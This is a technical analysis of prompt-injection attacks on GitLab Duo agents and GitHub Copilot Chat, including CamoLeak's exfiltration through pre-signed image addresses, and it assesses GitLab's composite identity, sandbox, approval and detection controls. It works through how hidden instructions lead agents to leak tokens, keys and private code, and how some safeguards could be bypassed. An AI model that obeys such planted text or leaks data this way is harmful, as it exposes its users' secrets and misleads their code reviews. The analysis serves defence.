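Mayraz found a similar weakness in Copilot Chat in June 2025. Legit Security named it CamoLeak, and the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists coverage of it from 8 October. The OECD's monitor classes it as an incident in which harm occurred, which seems too strong because Legit Security reports only its own tests.

Copilot, like Duo, had the same permissions as the person asking. Hidden text in a pull request made it read a private repository belonging to a private organisation and put the contents into a link. Mayraz wanted to use an image instead, so that no click would be needed, but GitHub had a defence that GitLab's chat window had lacked. Its Content Security Policy, which lists the places from which a browser may load a page's content, included only domains that GitHub owns.

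GitHub still has to show images from other sites, for instance on a project's introductory page. It uses Camo, a server that fetches outside images on the reader's behalf. When someone submits text containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that carries a cryptographic signature. Camo rejects any address without a valid signature. Copilot could not generate these signatures, so it could not create a working Camo address containing stolen data.

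Mayraz got round this by having GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. Each led to an invisible one-pixel image on Mayraz's server. In the hidden instructions, Mayraz included the whole set and asked Copilot to play a game in which it spelled out private text as a row of these images. The victim's browser requested the images from Camo, Camo fetched them from Mayraz's server, and the order of the requests spelled the text. The signatures were genuine and showed that GitHub had created each address, but they didn't cover the order of the addresses, which carried the stolen data.

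Each character takes one image request, so a 40-character key takes 40 requests, and the method suits short secrets better than whole repositories. Mayraz used it to steal the description of a zero-day flaw from an issue in a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's entire codebase for a keyword that marks keys to Amazon's cloud service, and leaked the result. Because the attacker can ask for a search without knowing which file holds the secret, this avoids much of the guesswork that the Duo attack requires.

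GitHub fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. Legit Security says that GitHub stopped displaying all images in Copilot Chat, while SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix as preventing the use of Camo to leak user data. The two descriptions are compatible, since a chat window without images makes no requests to Camo. Removing images is a blunt measure, but CamoLeak had shown that approving individual domains is unsafe if one of them forwards requests elsewhere. GitLab's patch also relies on a list of trusted domains, though these reports describe no way to misuse one of them.

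Mayraz had demonstrated the attack with a clicked link before turning to images. Legit Security mentions no change to links in Copilot Chat or to what Copilot could read.

Legit Security gives CamoLeak a CVSS score of 9.6 and no CVE number. CVE-2025-59145 refers to malicious code in a JavaScript package called color-name, not to CamoLeak, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-59145 Detail*).

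### Hidden text after the fixes

GitHub now removes text hidden in HTML comments from issues and pull request comments before Copilot cloud agent reads them. This agent is a separate product that changes code on its own once a user gives it a task. It also never receives comments from people who lack write access to the repository. GitHub describes these protections only for the cloud agent, so they do not show that Copilot Chat ignores hidden text.

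The filter would have blocked CamoLeak's hiding place if GitHub had applied it to pull request descriptions in the chat. It would do less against instructions hidden in source code, where Mayraz also put them on GitLab. An assistant that explains code has to read the comments in it, and a developer who asks for an explanation of a long file has probably not read every line.

GitLab relies more on telling the model what to ignore. It puts code and logs inside tags that mark them as material to work on, and instructs its discussion summariser to warn users about suspicious comments without repeating them. GitLab says these guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities". The tags in particular warrant caution, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can influence a model more than its label. GitLab has since added other controls for its agents, including software that can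 detect and block injection attempts.

A related flaw appeared in July 2026. Under certain conditions, GitLab's AI code review could give a user information from projects they had no right to see, because it did not properly neutralise untrusted content. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only versions 19.1 and 19.2 as affected, which suggests a recent change introduced the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026) gives a severity score of 4.3, based on the assumption that the attacker needs no action from anyone else, whereas rogerace had to wait for a project member to request a review. The notices do not specify where the untrusted content was or how the information got out.

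### Whose projects held the text

A company might try to shield its assistant from strangers' content by blocking it from reading projects outside the company. Whether this would have prevented each leak depends on who owned the public project.

| Case | Where the hidden text was | Outside project or outside contribution |
|---|---|---|
| joaxcar, March 2024 | A comment on an issue | Outside contribution: the victim owned the project |
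| joaxcar, April 2024 | An issue created by email | Outside contribution: the victim owned the project |
| Legit Security, GitLab Duo | A source file in a merge request | Not settled: the post does not name the project's owner |
| rogerace, June 2025 | A comment on a merge request | Outside contribution: the victim owned the project |
| Legit Security, CamoLeak | A pull request description | Not settled: the post does not make the owner clear |

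In every case where the report makes clear who wrote the hidden text, it was an outside contributor, so narrowing the assistant's read access from R(u) to M(u) would not have stopped the attack.

Both of Legit Security's attacks could reach a victim in the victim's own project or in someone else's. A stranger can usually propose a change to a public project, so an attacker could have put the Duo text in the victim's project. The attacker could also have put it in their own project and waited for someone to ask Duo what the code does. In the CamoLeak post, the notification to the repository's owner suggests that Mayraz had someone else's repository in mind, but Mayraz also stressed that the text could affect any user who visited the page. The same pull request is an outside contribution for the repository's owner and part of an outside project for a visitor from another company, so blocking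 outside projects would protect the visitor but not the owner.

The rule David C describes, in which a model loses privileges while it handles a stranger's text, would cover both people. In Mayraz's attack, Duo would have lost access to the private merge request as soon as it opened the file with the hidden instructions. To apply the rule, GitLab or GitHub would have to track who wrote each piece of text on a page, including individual lines of code, since a project's members and strangers may have edited the same file.

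## GitLab's agents: which projects each kind can read

GitLab sets what an agent can read according to how the agent runs, regardless of whose text it has just read. Its agents, collectively called the GitLab Duo Agent Platform, run in three ways. A flow works unattended on a build machine, for example to turn an issue into a merge request. GitLab Duo Agentic Chat answers questions and carries out tasks from a chat window on the GitLab website. Other agents run on a developer's computer, in a code editor or on the command line.

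On GitLab.com, all three kinds of agent can read other customers' public projects. Flows have narrower access to private projects than the users who start them, because GitLab checks a second account as well as the user's.

### Flows, web chat and editor agents

GitLab compares the three in its guide to agent threats. In June 2026 the guide described the following access for agents that have every available tool:

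| | Flow | Chat on the website | Agent in an editor or command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights GitLab checks | The user's and a service account's | The user's | The user's |
| Private material | What the user can read, within one top-level group | Everything the user can read | Everything the user can read, plus the local working directory |
| Public material | Public resources outside the group | Public resources outside the group | Public resources outside the group, plus the open web |

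Moving a task from chat to a flow reduces how much private code a prompt-injected agent could read, but it does not change whether the agent can open a hostile file in an outside project.

The limit to one group matters most for people who work for several customers. If a contractor has private projects at two companies, the agent can read both sets in every chat. An instruction in a public issue could make the agent fetch the first company's code while the contractor is working for the second. A flow set up by the second company could not read the first company's private projects.

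Editor agents can reach more private material than the table shows. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, an agent's shell commands can open all files, including files outside the project and files that Git is set to ignore. Developers often keep passwords in ignored files. The agent can also read the environment variables in the user's shell session, except for three GitLab tokens. Keys are often stored in these variables.

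An agent still opens a stranger's project only if something leads it there, such as a link the user pastes or a search result. GitLab lists search results among the material always available to Agentic Chat and to its software development flow. Agentic Chat can also find an item without its address if given a description, such as a merge request about authentication. Mayraz's planted text gave the full address of the private merge request. An attacker might now be able to describe the target instead, which would make it easier to attack people whose project names the attacker doesn't know.

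### How composite identity works

Flows have narrower private access because they use composite identity, which means GitLab checks both the user and the agent's own account. The original proposal, GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write tests. The user must have access to the project, and the records must show that an agent wrote the tests at that user's request.

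Neither a user's account nor a service account alone was enough for an agent. If the agent used the user's account, its work would look like the user's. GitLab's service accounts belong to programs instead of people, but GitLab had no way to attach a user to one, so an agent with only a service account might show users material they had no right to see.

GitLab has two guides with nearly the same title, GitLab's *Composite identity* for customers and GitLab's *Composite Identity* for its own developers. Together they describe the following steps:

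1. Someone enables a flow for a project. GitLab creates a service account in the customer's top-level group and adds it to the project with the Developer role.
2. A user starts the flow. GitLab issues an access token that belongs to the service account but also carries the user's number, in the form "user:123".
3. The flow sends this token with its requests to GitLab.
4. For each request, GitLab checks whether the service account can access the resource and whether the user can.
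5. If both can, GitLab allows the request, subject to the more restrictive of the two roles. If either cannot, GitLab refuses it.

When it introduced the scheme, GitLab (2025) explained that it denies access to a project if the agent can open it but the user cannot, and that a user's access to a confidential issue does not let the agent read it if the agent has no access of its own.

The scheme places the greatest restrictions on users with the most rights. The owner of a top-level group can open every project in it, but a flow that the owner starts can read a private project only if the service account has joined it. A Maintainer has more rights than a Developer, but a flow that a Maintainer starts has only Developer rights.

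GitLab checks the rights of the person who starts a flow, but someone else may have chosen the commands it runs. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns about a configuration file in the project that can list setup commands. These commands run with the credentials of whoever starts the flow. A colleague who can edit the file could therefore use a more senior user's access, within the limits of the service account. Customers can reduce this risk by requiring a trusted person to approve changes to the file.

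### Why the double check leaves public projects readable

Write s for the service account. Its read scope, like a user's, combines memberships and public material: R(s) = M(s) ∪ P. A flow can read only what is in both its user's scope and the service account's scope:

R(u) ∩ R(s) = (M(u) ∪ P) ∩ (M(s) ∪ P) = (M(u) ∩ M(s)) ∪ P

where ∩ means that a resource counts only if it is in both sets. The double check reduces the private part to the projects that both accounts have joined. It leaves P unchanged because both accounts could already read all of it.

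Suppose, for illustration, that a user can read 12 private projects, the service account is a member of one of them, and the platform has 1,000 public projects.

| | User alone | Flow with composite identity |
|---|---|---|
| Private projects | 12 | 1 |
| Public projects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All readable projects | 1,012 | 1,001 |

The flow can read 11 fewer private projects but the same number of public ones, so the public share of the projects it can read rises from 98.8% to 99.9%.

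The reduction is still useful, because an attacker who takes control of the flow can make it read only one private project instead of 12. But the reduction depends on how many projects the service account has joined. GitLab adds the service accounts of its ready-made flows, which it calls foundational flows, to every project where a customer has turned these flows on. If the customer has turned them on in all 12 projects, an injected flow can read all 12, including those where the user has never run it, so the double check does not protect this user's private projects.

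Composite identity also cannot separate public from confidential material within one project if the user and the service account can both read all of it. In a leak like the one rogerace demonstrated, a flow would pass the double check if both accounts could read the confidential issue.

GitLab states explicitly in its threat guide that flows can access public resources outside the group, and it explains why in its guide for developers. The check concerns access, and an account does not need to be a member to access a public project. The guide for customers could give the impression that flows cannot read outside projects. GitLab writes there that a flow has access to projects that the user can access and that the service account "has been added to", and nobody adds a customer's service account to a stranger's project. This wording fits private projects better.

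Having GitLab check a third or fourth account would help only if one of them could not read public projects. Even then, an agent that can run shell commands might still clone a public project anonymously by leaving out its token. By default, GitLab limits a flow's network access to the GitLab instance, but on GitLab.com that instance also hosts the outside projects.

### Flows that start on a schedule

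Scheduled automations now run without a user, and GitLab lists them as an exception to composite identity. They run as a dedicated service account, and that account's role is the only limit on what the flow can do, so their read scope is M(s) ∪ P. In the example above, a scheduled flow whose account belonged to one private project could read the same 1,001 projects as the flow the user started.

Scheduled flows don't use composite identity, so GitLab doesn't check whether a particular person can also read the projects the account belongs to. The account's memberships alone determine which private projects it can read, and adding it to more projects widens that access. When GitLab announced composite identity in January 2025, it wrote that such an identity could not access anything without a link to a human. It was then considering links to other kinds of account for fully autonomous work.

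A GitLab.com customer may find it hard to check afterwards which projects a flow read. Membership lists show only which projects a service account is allowed to access. GitLab records the REST API requests that flows make, but not their GraphQL requests or operations such as cloning a repository. These records appear in the log for the whole instance, not in a group's or project's log. GitLab owns the GitLab.com instance, so a customer presumably cannot open that log. The build machine's job logs do show the commands that a flow ran, including repository checkouts.

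### One account for everyone or one per group

GitLab also had to decide how widely to share each agent's service account. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* records two proposals. In one, a single account such as @claude would serve the entire instance, and people could call it wherever they had access. In the other, each group would have its own account, such as @claude-myproject.

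The arguments for shared accounts were mostly about convenience, since people could remember a short name, find the agent easily and use it without thinking about group boundaries. But any user could claim a popular name and perhaps impersonate a well-known agent, or reserve names without using them. GitLab also warned that a compromise of composite identity could affect all GitLab.com users.

Group accounts would limit the damage to one group and fit GitLab's existing permissions. But they would also mean longer names and more naming rules, and people would find it harder to discover agents outside their own group. The same document lists as a limitation of the existing system that service accounts are confined to single groups, so people can't use an agent across groups.

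GitLab chose group accounts for the first version. When a group owner adds a flow to the top-level group, GitLab automatically creates an account named after the group and the flow. A project maintainer then adds the flow to a project, which gives the account the Developer role there. People with at least the Developer role can start the flow by mentioning the account or assigning work to it. A stranger who comments on the project therefore should not be able to start the flow, but can still write text that it reads.

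The security argument is strong because a service account may have far more access than any one user. Suppose 200 customers each put an agent in 10 private projects. A shared account would belong to all 2,000 projects, and an attacker who got past the check on the user could read every one. If each customer's group had its own account, the same attack on one account would expose only 10 projects. Group accounts protect less against a flaw in the checking software, which every group relies on, but an attacker would still have to exploit the flaw through each group's account separately.

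GitLab's developer and customer guides differ slightly on which accounts flows use now. The developer guide describes instance-wide accounts as typical for features that GitLab builds, and recommends tightly scoped accounts for customers' own flows. The customer guide says that foundational flows, which GitLab builds, also get an account in each top-level group. The customer guide is more specific and matches the recorded decision, so it probably describes GitLab.com better. Under either design, the account can read all of P.

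### Running GitLab for a single customer

To stop an agent from reading outside projects, GitLab needs a limit that applies to public material too. If O is everything that belongs to the customer's organisation, a flow confined to O could read

(M(u) ∩ M(s)) ∪ (P ∩ O)

If the customer owns five of the 1,000 public projects in the example, the flow could read one private project and five public ones.

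A customer can avoid exposing its agents to outside public resources by using an instance with no other customers on it. In its comparison, GitLab lists this exposure only for multi-tenant instances. Customers can install GitLab on their own servers (GitLab Self-Managed) or pay GitLab to run a separate instance for them (GitLab Dedicated). In both cases, "public" covers only what people have published on that instance.

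On 24 August 2026, GitLab announced that Dedicated customers could run its AI Gateway, the service through which agents reach language models, in their own single-tenant environment and region. SecurityBrief UK reports that the gateway previously ran outside that environment. The change makes GitLab's agents more practical for customers with rules about where their data may go. Moving the gateway does not itself change what agents can read from GitLab, since each customer's separate instance already excludes other customers' projects.

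Single-tenant customers can also investigate more easily. GitLab says Self-Managed and Dedicated customers can search their own logs for requests made with a composite identity.

Strangers' text can still get in through imported libraries, and through issues and comments if the customer lets outsiders use the instance. An agent in an editor can open GitLab.com, or any other website, over the developer's network connection. Employees also can't use one account for both company work and open-source contributions. GitLab aimed an early plan for more isolated hosting at customers with private projects whose users did not need to contribute to public projects from the same account.

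### Excluding projects and restricting tools

GitLab's threat guide lists "project denylists" among the file restrictions for all three kinds of agent. The term seems to refer to what GitLab elsewhere calls context exclusions, not to a list of projects to avoid. A project's Maintainer or Owner uses context exclusions to list files and directories in that project that Duo should not read, in order to protect passwords and configuration files.

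Only the attacker could exclude a hostile file in the attacker's own project from what the agents read. Letting customers keep a list of blocked projects would also be a weak defence, because an attacker could create another project. A list of permitted projects would work better.

Exclusions do not reliably stop an agent from reading a file. GitLab calls them "best-effort only" when an agent runs. They do not apply to shell commands, and content from excluded files may appear in results from the text-search tool grep or from a code search across a group or the entire instance through GitLab's MCP server.

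Customers have more control over which tools an agent can use. In June 2026 GitLab released a beta that lets them allow a tool, require approval for it or block it. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, reading tools run without approval by default. The rules apply to a tool whichever project it reads, so an administrator who blocks the file-reading tool also stops the agent from using it on the customer's own files. A project can have stricter rules than its group, but these apply to agents working in that project and do not restrict the reading tool to a list of permitted projects.

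If users had to approve each read, they could notice an unfamiliar project. But an agent may open dozens of files in one task, and few people would check every request carefully.

According to GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping*, the setting that blocks outsiders' agents also applies to flows. But an approved agent could still read an outsider's project.

A token restricted to named projects comes closer to what customers need. In April 2026 GitLab released a beta of personal access tokens that users can limit to specific resources and actions. The beta covers about 75% of GitLab's REST API. The older tokens give access to every project and group that the user belongs to. GitLab presents the new ones as a way to limit the damage from a leaked token. They would help against outside text only if they also blocked access to public projects that the user had not listed. They also cannot simply replace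 the token in a flow, because composite identity supports only OAuth tokens.

### The planned Organization boundary

GitLab's planned Organizations could give GitLab.com customers some of the separation of a single-tenant instance. GitLab intends each Organization, a container above the top-level groups, to hold everything that belongs to one customer. GitLab's *Organizations roadmap* compares an isolated Organization to a self-managed installation, where users see only content relevant to them.

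GitLab's *Enforce Organization Data Isolation* divides data isolation into three parts. The software must identify which Organization a request belongs to, check whether that Organization is isolated and, if it is, stop the request from creating, reading or updating data that belongs to any other Organization. Creating an Organization is not enough to get this protection, because GitLab never treats a non-isolated Organization as a boundary.

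GitLab plans to confine a user's requests to their home Organization if that Organization is isolated, even when a request names another Organization. This should cover web chat, which runs as the user, and flows, because GitLab treats the human as the current user when it handles a composite identity token. Public projects outside the Organization would then be unreadable through those requests.

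GitLab wants to enforce the boundary at the database level. It considered adding a separate rule to each feature but concluded that this would be less robust, since developers would have to find and check every feature. Context exclusions have the same problem in the agents' tools, where shell commands and some searches bypass them. GitLab designed Organizations to separate customers' data and to let it move a customer between servers, so the protection against prompt injection would be a side effect.

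Customers cannot yet rely on the boundary. On 18 June 2026 GitLab reported that all the enforcement work was behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps unfinished software from ordinary users, and that its impact was hard to predict. In July GitLab's *Organizations platform release status* still listed the administration page and the menu for switching Organizations as experimental. Only the team building Organizations and selected colleagues could use them. GitLab set a target of 11 September for a beta, but its developer guide that month described it as not yet launched.

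Existing customers may have to wait longer than new ones. The roadmap gives new customers isolated Organizations first, without moving any existing data. GitLab's *Organizations Feature Parity* requires every current feature to work before the company migrates any paying customer. GitLab has also put on hold an earlier version, described in its *Cells 1.0*, in which all Organizations would have been private and their users could not have interacted with others.

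Less outside text would remain in a private Organization than in a public one. GitLab plans to allow both kinds, and a private one can contain only private projects, so it would have none of the public issues and merge requests where strangers usually leave text. Outsiders could still send in text by email, as in joaxcar's second attack, if the customer lets them create issues that way.

An editor agent could also get around the boundary by making anonymous requests. The rule that confines users to their home Organization works only when GitLab can identify the user, and anyone can fetch a public project from GitLab.com without signing in. To prevent this, the customer would have to restrict the agent's network access as well as its GitLab account.

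## GitLab's agents: what limits the damage after a hostile text is read

Every kind of GitLab agent on GitLab.com can read public text from strangers, so customers rely on other controls to limit what an agent can do if it follows a hidden instruction. Flows run in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses they can reach. Chat and editor agents depend mostly on the user to refuse a harmful action.

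GitLab compares the controls in its guide to agent threats:

| Control | Flow on a build machine | Chat on the website | Agent in an editor or command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Network rules | GitLab only, by default | None, but it can send data only to GitLab | None |
| Where it can write on GitLab | The customer's top-level group | Public and private projects | Public and private projects |
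| Limits on tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | None | Before writing to GitLab | Before writing to GitLab or running a command |
| Injection detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret redaction | Yes | No | Yes |

GitLab concludes that "sandboxing, scope restrictions, and tool limitations break the lethal trifecta" for flows. It says the other two kinds have the full trifecta unless someone strictly limits their tools.

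These protections depend on where an agent runs. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, a flow that a developer starts in an editor runs on the developer's computer. Since version 19.4, GitLab's command-line tool has also used the Developer Flow, which creates merge requests from issues on the website. The same flow therefore has a sandbox on a build machine but may have none on a laptop. GitLab's sandbox guide mentions a separate local sandbox, but the threat guide lists none for agents on a developer's computer.

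### The sandbox and its network rule

An earlier GitLab proposal described full network access as the default on build machines. GitLab now restricts flows with Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* sets out the default limits. A flow can write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, and it cannot read the machine's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. It can see only the environment variables that the agent platform and Git need. It can send network requests only to its own machine, the GitLab instance and the GitLab service that runs agents.

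This network rule would have stopped the attack on Ask Gordon, in which the assistant sent private data to the researchers' server. On GitLab.com, though, the permitted instance also hosts the attacker's projects, so a list of permitted domains that allows a comment on the customer's private project also allows one on the attacker's public project. The rule is much stronger on a company's own GitLab installation, where outsiders have no accounts and cannot read what a flow posts.

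Customers can also permit more domains. GitLab recommends a long list, mainly for downloading software, and warns that some of the domains could be used to steal data. The list includes Amazon's storage service, where anyone can rent space and log incoming requests. It also includes Camo, the image server that Mayraz used to leak data from Copilot Chat. The list is off by default, and the owner of a top-level group can stop individual projects from turning it on or adding other domains.

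Sometimes the sandbox does not start. A customer's own software image may lack the sandbox program, or the build machine may refuse the permissions it needs. By default, the flow then runs anyway, with no network rules and only a warning in the job log. The group's owner can make the job fail instead. Even then, GitLab checks only that a command called srt is present, and a project that uses its own image or setup script controls which program has that name.

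Setup scripts, which install the software a flow needs, run before the sandbox starts. According to GitLab, the credentials available to a script include the OAuth token issued for the user who started the flow, a Git password and a token for the agent service. The agent has not read anything yet, so the danger comes from the code the script runs.

GitLab reads the script only from the project's default branch, so a stranger cannot change it by opening a merge request. But one of GitLab's example scripts installs every package listed in a separate file, requirements.txt. If a flow checked out a stranger's branch before running that script, the stranger could choose the packages, whose code would run outside the sandbox with the user's token present. A compromised package already listed on the default branch would have the same access.

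### Limiting writes to one group

An attacker who cannot receive data on an outside server needs the agent to write it somewhere the attacker can read. Write W for the places where an agent can write on GitLab, and a for the attacker. The attacker's read scope is R(a) = M(a) ∪ P, so the agent can leak data by posting it anywhere in

W ∩ R(a)

A chat agent can write to public projects across GitLab.com, including the attacker's own. A flow can write only within the customer's top-level group. An attacker with no memberships in that group can read only its public part, so if the group has no public projects, the flow cannot post anywhere the attacker can read.

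In the earlier example, the customer owned five of GitLab.com's 1,000 public projects. A chat agent could post stolen data in all 1,000 if they all accepted comments from the user, while a flow could post it in at most the customer's five. But an attacker needs only one, and the project where the attacker planted the hidden instruction may be among the five.

GitLab's *Add service account validation for Duo Code Review API endpoint* shows how this limit works for review comments. When a flow submits a comment, GitLab checks that the top-level group that created the service account is the same one that contains the project, so a review flow cannot use its own account to comment on another customer's project.

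If a flow can run shell commands, the attacker might get round that check by including an access token for their own account in the hidden instruction and telling the flow to post private code with it. The network rule would allow the request because it goes to gitlab.com, and the check on the customer's service account would not apply. GitLab does not describe this attack and may have other checks that would stop it, but the risk is still a good reason not to give a flow a shell when it only needs to read and comment.

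Limiting writes to the group also doesn't prevent sabotage within it. A flow that follows injected instructions could still damage issues or change code in the customer's own projects, as far as its tools and role allow.

### A build token in a public comment

One of the two example attacks in GitLab's threat guide involves a flow. An attacker hides instructions in a merge request to a public project, and a developer assigns a code review agent to it. The agent runs on a build machine, reads the changes and follows the instructions. It runs a command that prints a CI token (a credential for the build job) and includes the token in its review. The review is public, so the attacker can read the token.

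The network rule does not prevent this, because the comment goes to GitLab. The limit on writes does not help either if the public project belongs to the customer's group, as it normally would when a member assigns the group's own agent. Nobody has to approve the comment, and the example assumes that injection detection has failed.

Limiting the agent's tools should stop the attack. GitLab recommends that a code review agent not have the tool for running commands, and without that tool the agent could not print the token. The sandbox may also help by hiding variables that the flow does not need. But Git needs credentials to reach a private repository, so the sandbox may not hide every secret.

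GitLab's conclusion that flows are safe is therefore hard to reconcile with its own table. GitLab bases that conclusion partly on "tool limitations", but in the table it assumes that every agent has all the available tools. A flow with every tool could carry out the attack in the example unless the sandbox or secret redaction protected the token.

A stolen token might be of little use, since GitLab removes the temporary pipeline when a flow finishes. Private source code stays valuable for longer, and an attacker can steal it without the agent running any commands. The agent only needs to read a file in a private project and post its contents in a comment. A review agent normally has tools for both, so removing its command tool would not prevent this theft. Composite identity would still limit which private projects the flow could read.

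If a group contains a public project, a flow can therefore have all three parts of the trifecta: private data, strangers' text and a public place to write. However, the attacker has fewer places to collect the data than with a chat agent.

### Secret redaction and injection detection

Gitleaks is one of two filters that could interrupt either kind of leak. It looks for passwords and keys and redacts them on the machine where the agent runs. GitLab (2025) said this was meant to catch secrets before the software sends them on. In the token example, it could keep the token out of the model's context, so the agent would be unable to repeat it.

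Gitleaks works best on secrets with a recognisable format, which ordinary source code lacks. An injected agent with a shell could encode a key, as Mayraz's instructions made Duo do with private code, and a scanner looking for the original format might miss it. Website chat does not have the Gitleaks filter, even though it can read private files that contain passwords.

Injection detection runs on GitLab's servers for all three kinds of agent, using software from the security company HiddenLayer. GitLab's *Add a top-level group setting to control prompt scanning* introduced three settings: no checks, log only and interrupt. The default on GitLab.com is log only, so the scanner records any attack it detects but lets the request continue. It blocks requests only if a group's owner chooses "interrupt".

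Logs could help an investigator find out how a secret reached a public comment, but by then the attacker may have copied the secret. GitLab does not explain the default. If blocking is on, a false alarm would stop legitimate work, and developers who write about prompt injection would probably trigger some false alarms. Scanning, with or without blocking, sends prompt data to a third party, so some customers might turn it off. Even with blocking on, some reworded attacks would probably get through.

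### Approval by a person

Flows do not normally ask for approval while they work, but GitLab 19.2, released on 16 July 2026, lets creators of custom flows add points where the flow waits for a person's approval (GitLab, 2026). Requiring approval before a public comment is posted could prevent the token leak, if the person noticed the token.

Website chat also asks for the user's approval before it hands a task to one of GitLab's ready-made flows, a feature from the same release. The user gives that approval before the flow reads anything, so they cannot yet know what a hidden instruction will make it do. Customers can also have merge requests reviewed automatically, without anyone requesting each review. They can exclude merge requests by author or branch, but an exclusion list works better for known bots than for strangers whose usernames nobody knows in advance.

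In the other example attack in GitLab's guide, a developer asks an editor agent to review a merge request in a public project. Hidden instructions make the agent run a command that reads the developer's private SSH key, then post the key as a review comment. The agent should need approval twice, once for the command and once for the comment. A developer who read the first request would have good reason to refuse, because a code review does not require a private key. An attacker could avoid the second request by having one command both read the key and send it out, since nothing restricts an editor agent's network access.

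Website chat needs approval only for writes to GitLab. It can read private projects without approval, so private data may already be in the model's context when the user sees an approval request. GitLab says the approval card shows the tool's name and a description of the action. If the description doesn't include the whole comment, the user could miss a secret in the middle of a long review comment.

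Repeated approval requests also wear people down. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, who demonstrated the attack through GitHub's MCP server, suspected, but had not measured, that many users choose an "always allow" policy, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. GitLab's *[DAP] Remember command/tool approvals* describes the same pressure, since a task can involve many searches and test runs and the user has to click for each one.

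If an administrator allows it, GitLab remembers an approval for the rest of a session, but only for the same tool with the same arguments. This is safer than Gordon's session approval, which covers every shell command. However, an approved command can still run different code later. For example, a developer might approve a command that runs the project's tests, and an agent following injected instructions might then change those tests.

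GitLab's *[DAP] Enable tool approval with wildcard/pattern approvals* lists a broader option that would approve a tool with any arguments. If the tool runs commands, a single approval could then let the agent run a command that steals a key as well as the project's tests. The plan in GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* to keep approvals between sessions is on pause.

GitLab's command-line tool has two modes in which the agent acts without asking the user for approval. Auto mode, which is off by default, lets it run commands and change GitLab resources. GitLab advises using this mode only in trusted repositories and away from sensitive credentials. Headless mode, which is meant for scripts, approves everything automatically. Approval is the main protection for an editor or command-line agent that runs outside a container, so without it, little limits what the agent can do.

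### Conflicting defaults for tool approval

Administrators can set rules for individual tools, but GitLab's documentation gives two different defaults. A table in GitLab's guide to tool governance says that tools that only read can run without approval, while tools that write or delete need approval first. The same guide later says that a tool with no rule defaults to "Always Allow". If the second is correct, an agent could post or delete without approval in any group whose owner had not set rules for those tools.

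The table is more likely to be right, because GitLab's plan for the feature has the same defaults. GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* also records that an unset rule defaults to asking, and that administrators' rules had not been applied in editor and command-line sessions.

GitLab's descriptions also differ on where the rules apply. An earlier version of the guide said they covered flows, but a later version says they have no effect on flows that run on build machines. For agents on a developer's computer, enforcement depends on a feature flag that is off by default, according to GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`*. GitLab plans to turn it on group by group, starting with its own.

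Putting these together gives the following behaviour when an administrator has set no rules:

| Where the agent runs | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| Chat on the website | Reading tools run freely; other tools ask |
| Editor or command line, flag off | The program's own approval settings apply |
| Editor or command line, flag on | Reading tools run freely; other tools ask |
| Flow on a build machine | Tools run without asking |

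The last row matters most for the token example. A review flow on a build machine would post its review publicly even if an administrator had set the commenting tool to "Always Ask" and expected to see each review first. To limit that flow, someone has to remove the tool from the flow's definition or add a checkpoint to a custom flow.

GitLab's *UX Proposal* suggests another approach, in which users approve a flow's tools before it starts. This would give them more control over runner flows, but it would work more like a tool restriction than a review of each action. For example, someone who wants a review posted would have to allow the commenting tool before seeing what the comment will contain. The proposal also predicts that most users will accept the defaults or switch whole categories on or off.

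### Separating the reader from the writer

GitLab recommends splitting a risky task between two agents. In its example, a reader agent with no tools for posting examines the merge request and prepares an analysis. A writer agent with no tools for reading then receives the analysis and posts it as a comment. GitLab contrasts this with a single agent that can read files, comment and update the merge request.

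The split limits what an attacker can do. Hidden instructions reach the reader first, and the reader cannot change or post anything. If the writer follows an instruction that remains in the reader's analysis, it can only post comments, not open another private file or update the merge request. Part of that benefit comes from removing the update tool, which GitLab could also have done for the single agent.

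GitLab goes further and says the split blocks the injection. In its diagram, the reader paraphrases the merge request, so the attacker's instructions may spoil the analysis but do not reach the writer. This relies on the reader paraphrasing faithfully after reading hostile text, but an injected reader could copy the instructions into its analysis word for word. GitLab tells the reader never to treat merge request data as instructions, but this is only an instruction, which the model may not follow.

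The writer may also receive some of the attacker's text directly. Its prompt has a space for "merge request details", but the example does not define what goes there. If a developer filled it with the title and description, the writer would receive text written by the person who opened the merge request.

A greater weakness is that private data can leak without the writer following any hostile instruction. The reader can still open and search files, so a hidden instruction could make it find a password in the code and present the password as part of a bug report. The writer would then post the report, as GitLab instructed it to. Together the two agents have every part of the trifecta, though neither does alone, because the writer posts the reader's answer as a public comment.

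The token in GitLab's example is a poor test of this. GitLab's diagram shows the single agent taking the token from the environment, but the configuration beside it includes no tool for running commands. The agent's file tools should not reach the environment either, if GitLab's limit to files that Git tracks works as described. The lack of a command tool would therefore protect the token in both versions. A password saved in the repository would be a better test, since both the single agent and the reader could open the file containing it.

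The attacker can also influence the review without stealing anything. Mayraz had already made Duo describe a malicious merge request as safe. With two agents, the reading agent could reach the same false conclusion, and the writing agent would publish it in the professional tone its instructions require.

A developer could make the connection between the agents narrower by replacing the written analysis with fixed fields. The reader might return only a line number and a type of problem for each finding. With 1,024 possible lines and 16 types, one finding carries at most

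log₂(1,024 × 16) = 14 bits

of information, and ten findings carry at most 140. A 40-character key made from 64 possible symbols contains 240 bits, so a reader would need at least two such reviews to leak it, where a single sentence of ordinary text would do. Fixed fields would also leave no room for a copied instruction. The cost is a much less useful review, because the reader could not explain a problem or suggest a fix.

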